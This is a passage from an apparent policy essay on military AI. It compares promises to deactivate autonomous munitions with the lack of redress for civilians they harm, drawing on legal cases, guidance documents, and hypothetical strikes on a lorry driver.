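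Mauri concludes that the gap is no reason to ban autonomous weapons, because states could fill it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely states are to do so.

### Who can prove what happened

A family needs evidence to prove a breach, or even just to prove whose weapon it was. LawPod's guests describe a "triple black box" of opaque models, military secrecy and responsibility spread over many people. Human Rights Watch adds that investigators may not know what data went into a system, and that sensors, software and displays can interact in ways that are hard to trace. Sometimes evidence is missing only because nobody kept proper documentation.

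The driver's family would want at least the following records.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch order and permitted area | What the commander knew and authorised | The army |
| Video and the software's labels | What the munition detected, and how certain the software's output was | The army, if the munition transmitted them |
| Version of the model and its settings | Whether this was the software that had passed the tests | The army and the supplier |
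| Training data and test results | Whether lorries with cranes had confused it before | The supplier and the army's testers |
| The operator's actions, with times | Whether anyone looked, and could have stopped it | The army |
| Error reports from earlier missions | Whether the mistake was still a surprise | The army and the supplier |

The family holds none of these records. The army can classify its files, and the supplier can claim that its files are trade secrets. Some records may not exist, because a munition destroys its stored data when it explodes. If jamming cut the radio link, the last seconds of video would also be lost.

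Secrecy can also hide negligence. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia, killing three civilian engineers and others on board. The engineers' widows sued, and the Air Force withheld its accident report, claiming it contained military secrets. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953 without reading the report. About half a century later, the daughter of one of the engineers obtained a copy. It contained little about secret equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance.

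Filler is more hopeful about digital records. Decisions made under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, and people remember them badly. AI systems can record the information they processed and the options they rejected, often far more objectively than a person could. Filler thinks such a record would supply the evidence needed to hold a commander to account, and would not excuse him.

The *Vincennes* case supports this, because without the ship's own data, the Navy's inquiry might have had only the crew's mistaken word that the airliner was descending. Records of what people did with a system's output can be just as revealing. According to an investigation cited by Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a suspected fighter in Gaza. A log showing the times of those approvals would make it implausible to call them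 careful checks.

Software also has an advantage over a human witness, because engineers can run it again. With the same version and the same video, they can check whether it mislabels the lorry a second time, then remove the crane from the picture to see whether the label changes. They may still not learn why the model treats cranes as radars. Crootof warns that people who expect to settle responsibility by "looking at the code" underestimate how complex modern systems are. But a family needs to show that the error was repeatable and that proper testing would have revealed it, which does not require a full explanation of the model.

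Investigating an AI model's mistake depends on the army keeping the version it used. The Pentagon now wants to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of their release, so the model that made the mistake may be gone before anyone investigates. Armies would have to save a copy of the software and its settings whenever a strike may have harmed civilians.

AI could also help search for victims. LawPod's guests consider using it to combine data from many sources and identify which reports need attention first. They want charities to pair such tools with documentation centred on the people affected. A program can match a strike's coordinates to a video from the same street in seconds, though it will still miss deaths that nobody recorded.

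Whether AI makes proof harder for the family therefore depends largely on who has to produce the records. In the Chora case, the Dutch state lost because it could not explain why its forces had bombed a home. If courts treated missing logs the same way, an army that deleted them or never made them would lose more cases. A 2024 European Union directive already applies a version of this rule to ordinary products, including software. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a product is too complex for the claimant to prove a defect, they can also presume one if she shows that it is likely.

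## Deactivation and redress compared

The documents that promise military AI can be switched off contain almost nothing that would support a claim by the driver's family. They cover how armed forces should build and use AI, and hardly mention the people it harms.

### What the guidance offers victims

Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared seven sets of principles from the United States, Britain, NATO, Singapore, the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, the Political Declaration and the REAIM summit in Seoul. He sorted their contents under seven headings, from lawfulness to governability. Three of the sets (the American and NATO principles and the Political Declaration) mention disengaging or deactivating a system. None of his headings concerns remedy, compensation or victims.

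The Department of Defense's five principles and NATO's six do not mention payment, apology or anyone a system has injured. Each list fills less than a page, so a reader is unlikely to miss a relevant phrase.

A few passages come close to addressing redress. Singapore holds both developers and users responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, a word the Pentagon dropped from its own principles. Britain wants clear human responsibility so that there is accountability for outcomes. As Liivoja points out, none of the documents defines these terms. He takes accountability to mean that someone can make you explain and justify what you did. By that definition, a general who explains a strike to his minister has been accountable, even if the victims' families never hear the explanation.

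Britain's internal rules, JSP 936, come closest to mentioning people like the driver. Staff must identify everyone an AI system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess its impact on each group. The assessment happens before anyone is hurt and gives the widow no claim, but it could still help her. If it listed road users as a group at risk, it would be hard to call her husband's death unforeseeable.

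The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 included a duty to investigate incidents but nothing on compensation. The version that states agreed in September 2026 may differ, but it was not yet public when AFP reported the agreement in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026). In the debate the day before, Peru counted the accountability clauses among the text's major achievements, according to the United Nations transcript. It singled out two points, that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine and that a responsible human chain of command must operate these weapons. Both points concern who answers to the state and do not cover what the state owes a victim.

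The guidance does cover redress indirectly. All the international sets of guidance require compliance with international law, which includes the duty to repair the harm from a breach. NATO's version also names human rights law, "as applicable", which includes a right to a remedy. But this only restates obligations states already have, and it provides no redress to a family whose relative died in a lawful strike.

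### How civilian rules on AI differ

Rules for civilian AI often cover both stopping a system and helping the people it harms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Under these principles, people adversely affected by an AI system should get enough information to challenge the result. A 2024 revision added a call for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that "risks causing undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways. This makes harm a separate reason to intervene, which the American and NATO wording does not do.

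In its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, asks governments to ensure that harms caused through AI systems are "investigated and redressed". It also advises that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI.

Neither text expressly excludes defence, but both are non-binding, and neither organisation has authority over armies. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021.

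The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, requires its members to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent their existing obligations require. They must also record relevant information and let people complain to a competent authority. But the convention does not cover national defence. This exclusion was almost automatic, because the Council's 1949 statute keeps defence outside its work. Still, the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the same organisation, judged Germany's investigation of the Kunduz bombing.

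The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. For high-risk civilian systems, it requires a stop button or something similar, and it lets people complain to a regulator. One reason its preamble gives for the exemption is that public international law is better suited to regulating AI in the use of lethal force. That is reasonable for the conduct of attacks, but it works badly for victims, because international law seldom lets them bring claims themselves.

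The Pentagon must have known about redress when it left it out of its AI principles, since the United States had backed the OECD principles nine months earlier. But there is a good reason not to copy the civilian rules directly, which is that the right to challenge a decision transfers poorly to war. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software can appeal and may still get the loan, but an army can't warn a suspected fighter that software has put him on a target list and invite him to object. However, the duty to investigate a harm afterwards and put it right transfers quite well.

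### The two safeguards side by side

| | Deactivation | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before or during an attack, or between attacks | After the harm |
| Who holds the duty | The armed force, through its designers, commanders and operators | The state; for voluntary payments, a commander decides |
| Who benefits | People the system might hit next, and the army's own troops | The people already harmed, and their families |
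| What triggers it | In the guidance, unintended behaviour | For reparation, a breach of law; for a voluntary payment, harm plus a decision to pay |
| Legal force | Mostly policy; a legal duty to call off some attacks | A legal duty after a breach, which victims can rarely enforce; otherwise voluntary |
| Who can check it | Mainly the army, its suppliers and official auditors | The family knows what it received; courts and journalists can check some cases |
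| What it costs | Equipment, testing and missions lost to needless shutdowns | Payments, care, investigators and, sometimes, a public admission |

Redress has the firmer legal basis, because the duty to repair a breach is settled law, while the duty to build an off switch is for now mostly a promise. Liivoja finds no specific rule of humanitarian law that corresponds to governability, but he suggests some legal grounds for it, including the duty of constant care. A weapon that behaves unexpectedly and that nobody can deactivate might also be unlawful, because an attacker cannot limit its effects. If states accepted that reasoning, some weapons would legally need an off switch.

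In practice, armies have stronger reasons to keep a promise to deactivate military AI than to honour the legal duty of redress. But outsiders can check redress more easily. A widow owed redress knows whether anyone has apologised to her or paid her, but she cannot tell whether the munitions that still fly over her road would stop on command.

### Why armed forces promised one and not the other

Self-interest explains much of why armies accept deactivation more readily than redress. Off switches benefit armies themselves, as in Liivoja's example of a system that tends to cause friendly fire. No rule of humanitarian law protects soldiers from their own side's weapons, but such a system would clearly be a problem under the governability principle. NATO set out its principles in a strategy for adopting AI faster and keeping the alliance's technological edge, and an off switch fits that strategy.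 Redress would let outsiders demand files and money, and might force a government to admit that it killed the wrong person.

But the Geneva draft used "should" for deactivation and "must" for investigating incidents, the opposite of what we would expect if self-interest were the whole explanation. Armies also sometimes want to pay. The United States made hundreds of condolence payments a year in Afghanistan when it needed the goodwill of Afghans.

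Campaigners have set similar priorities, though they have no reason to protect an army's budget. *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' statement on the accountability part of the Geneva draft, argues that accountability requires meaningful human control and does not mention remedy. People who fear a new kind of weapon naturally try to prevent deaths before they discuss redress.

Armed forces could also argue that redress belongs in their general policy on civilian harm and needs no clause about AI. This is a strong argument, because a special rule would treat civilians harmed by AI differently from those harmed by other weapons, and the Pentagon's Instruction 3000.17 already covers harm from any weapon. AI principles are also largely instructions to people who design and buy systems, and the engineers who build a deactivation switch have no authority over claims for redress.

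The argument depends on the general policy working, so it is much less persuasive now that the Pentagon has cut most of the staff who carry out that policy and has almost stopped making payments. The principles also repeat other duties that apply to every weapon, such as obeying the law, so the drafters were willing to restate existing duties.

States have agreed in earlier weapons treaties to help the people those weapons injure. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions requires each member to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to victims in areas under its control, whether or not anyone broke the law. The main duty falls on the state where the victims live, not the one that dropped the bombs, which probably made the duty easier to accept.

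The appeal to general policy probably explains better than self-interest why the drafters left redress out, but it is a poor reason to keep leaving it out. Self-interest better explains why governments have since done so little to repair the general policy.

### Four cases

An army launches ten munitions. One kills the lorry driver, and the operator sees the wreck on video and switches off the other nine. This is what the guidance envisages, and it may save other drivers' lives, but the driver's family gets nothing from it. If the mistake was reasonable, they may have no right to reparation and so depend on a voluntary payment.

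A shutdown may help harmed civilians prove their case, because it records when the army decided that the weapon was misbehaving. But a commander who knows that a shutdown will be used as evidence against him may hesitate to order one. American civil courts have dealt with a similar problem. If a shopkeeper mends a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer can't use the repair to prove negligence, though she can use it to show that a repair was possible if the shopkeeper denies it. A rule like this for shutdowns would be sensible, provided the army still had to hand over the software and the records from before the strike.

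**The commander could have stopped the system but chose not to.** This time the operator recognises the lorry with fifteen seconds to spare and tells his commander, who does not want to lose the munition and lets it continue. The army has kept to the "governable" principle but broken the legal duty to call off the attack, so the state owes reparation. The commander may also have committed a war crime, because he knew what he was hitting.

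The unused switch strengthens the widow's claim. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to cancel such an attack, and a working switch is good evidence that cancelling was feasible. She would still have to show that the commander knew about the lorry, that he had enough time, and that the deactivation command would have reached the munition.

Better evidence also helps only if a court will hear the claim. An American court following the ruling on the Iranian airliner would dismiss the claim even if the commander had acted deliberately, but a Dutch court might well ask the state to explain why nobody deactivated the system.

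If failing to use a deactivation switch counts against an army, the army may prefer weapons without one. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves too little time to check targets should not be able to cite the lack of time as an excuse for not checking them. The same logic would close the loophole for switches, because an army that left out the radio receiver could not plead that recalling the munition was impossible. A court would have to ask whether leaving out the receiver was reasonable, as it is for an artillery shell.

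**The system could not be stopped, but it harmed nobody.** The munition does not respond to three commands to deactivate and explodes on an empty hillside. There is no victim, so there is nothing to redress and no family will go to court. Using the munition may still have been unlawful if the army could not predict or limit what the munition would do.

A duty to pay is a poor safeguard against this kind of failure, because the army pays nothing until somebody dies. The failed commands are a warning that the army can use only if someone reports them. The December draft's duty to investigate covered incidents that "may involve violations" of humanitarian law, which an army could easily read as excluding this one. Civil aviation has a better system, in which crews report serious near misses as well as crashes. Armed forces could similarly require a report of every failed stop command.

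**The system worked as intended, and the deaths were lawful.** The commander sends the munition against an important radar beside a block of flats. He expects that a family on the ground floor may die, and reasonably judges that the advantage outweighs the harm. The family dies, and his judgement proves correct. Neither safeguard gives the relatives anything, because the munition did what its commander intended and the attack broke no rule. They can hope for an ex gratia payment, but they would be entitled to money only under a system of liability without fault that covered lawful harm.

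Only one of the four cases clearly breaches the American principle, and it is the one in which nobody was hurt.

### Would a duty to pay make armies stop sooner?

In theory, having to compensate civilians could give an army a financial reason to deactivate a faulty weapon. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault makes one attack in ten kill a civilian, and a group of munitions has 20 attacks left. If the army carries on, it can expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 deaths. If it stops, it loses munitions worth $200,000. A decent commander would not decide on money alone, but stopping would cost less than carrying on if the army had to pay more than $100,000 per death.

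| Payment per death | Expected cost of carrying on | Cost of stopping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $200,000 | Carry on |
| $5,000, an American local commander's limit | $10,000 | $200,000 | Carry on |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | No difference |
| $300,000, as for wage earners on the Iranian airliner | $600,000 | $200,000 | Stop |

The sums that armies usually offer hardly affect their decision whether to stop using an AI system. A duty to pay would give an army a financial reason to stop only if the amounts were much higher.

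Even then, it would probably have little effect on an operator with twenty seconds to act, who won't be thinking about the defence budget. It could matter more to the officials who decide whether to fit a second radio link or ground a type of munition after its third mistake, because they have time to do the calculation. But the money would have to come out of the armed force's own budget, because these officials would have no reason to change anything if the national treasury paid.

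The American judges in the airliner case worried that lawsuits would make soldiers hesitate. Hesitation may save the driver when an operator doubts what he is looking at, but it could be fatal for a crew facing an incoming ballistic missile.

A duty to pay could also backfire. An army that owes $300,000 for every civilian death it confirms has a reason to confirm fewer. It could switch off a faulty system promptly and still describe the dead driver as a fighter. Higher payments therefore make independent investigation more important. There seems to be no direct evidence on how any of these incentives would work, since no state has accepted such a duty for combat.

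### A redress scheme for military AI

Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing for UN talks on military AI contains the most direct proposal to fill the gap. It urges states to set up "accessible mechanisms" that fulfil people's rights to remedy and redress, "with specific regard to AI systems in the military domain". People who cannot find out what happened cannot obtain a remedy, so the organisation also wants governments to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force.

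The proposal is a single recommendation, however, and does not specify who would run or fund the mechanisms, or whether a victim would have to prove a breach. The reference to "rights" suggests that proof of a breach would be necessary, in which case the family in the flats would still get nothing.

The organisation also gives redress a lower priority than control. It calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have taken certain steps on data, human control, careful decision-making, and the predictability and traceability of systems. Setting up a redress scheme is not one of these steps, so a state could complete them all and resume AI targeting without one.

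The briefing's scope is also awkward, because it covers AI that supports decisions but leaves out autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty. A scheme with the same limit would cover a driver killed by an officer acting on software's advice, but not one killed by a munition that selected him by itself. To tell whether the scheme applied to her, the driver's widow would need to know which of these had happened, and she lacks that information.

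A better design would open the scheme to every civilian harmed in a military operation, whatever the weapon, and limit the AI-specific rules to evidence. Armies would have to save the version of the software they used, the operator's log and a record of any failed stop commands. An independent body with access to classified files would examine these records and tell the victim's family as much as it safely could. This would avoid creating two classes of victim and still address the difficulty of getting evidence, which AI makes worse.

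States would resist even this. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said when it joined the consensus in Geneva that nothing in the report should be read as requiring the sharing of source code or training data. Governments and suppliers have legitimate secrets, and publishing a working weapon's code would help the enemy defeat it. But an independent examiner could rerun the software at a secure site without publishing anything, and tell the widow whether it still mistook the lorry for a radar.
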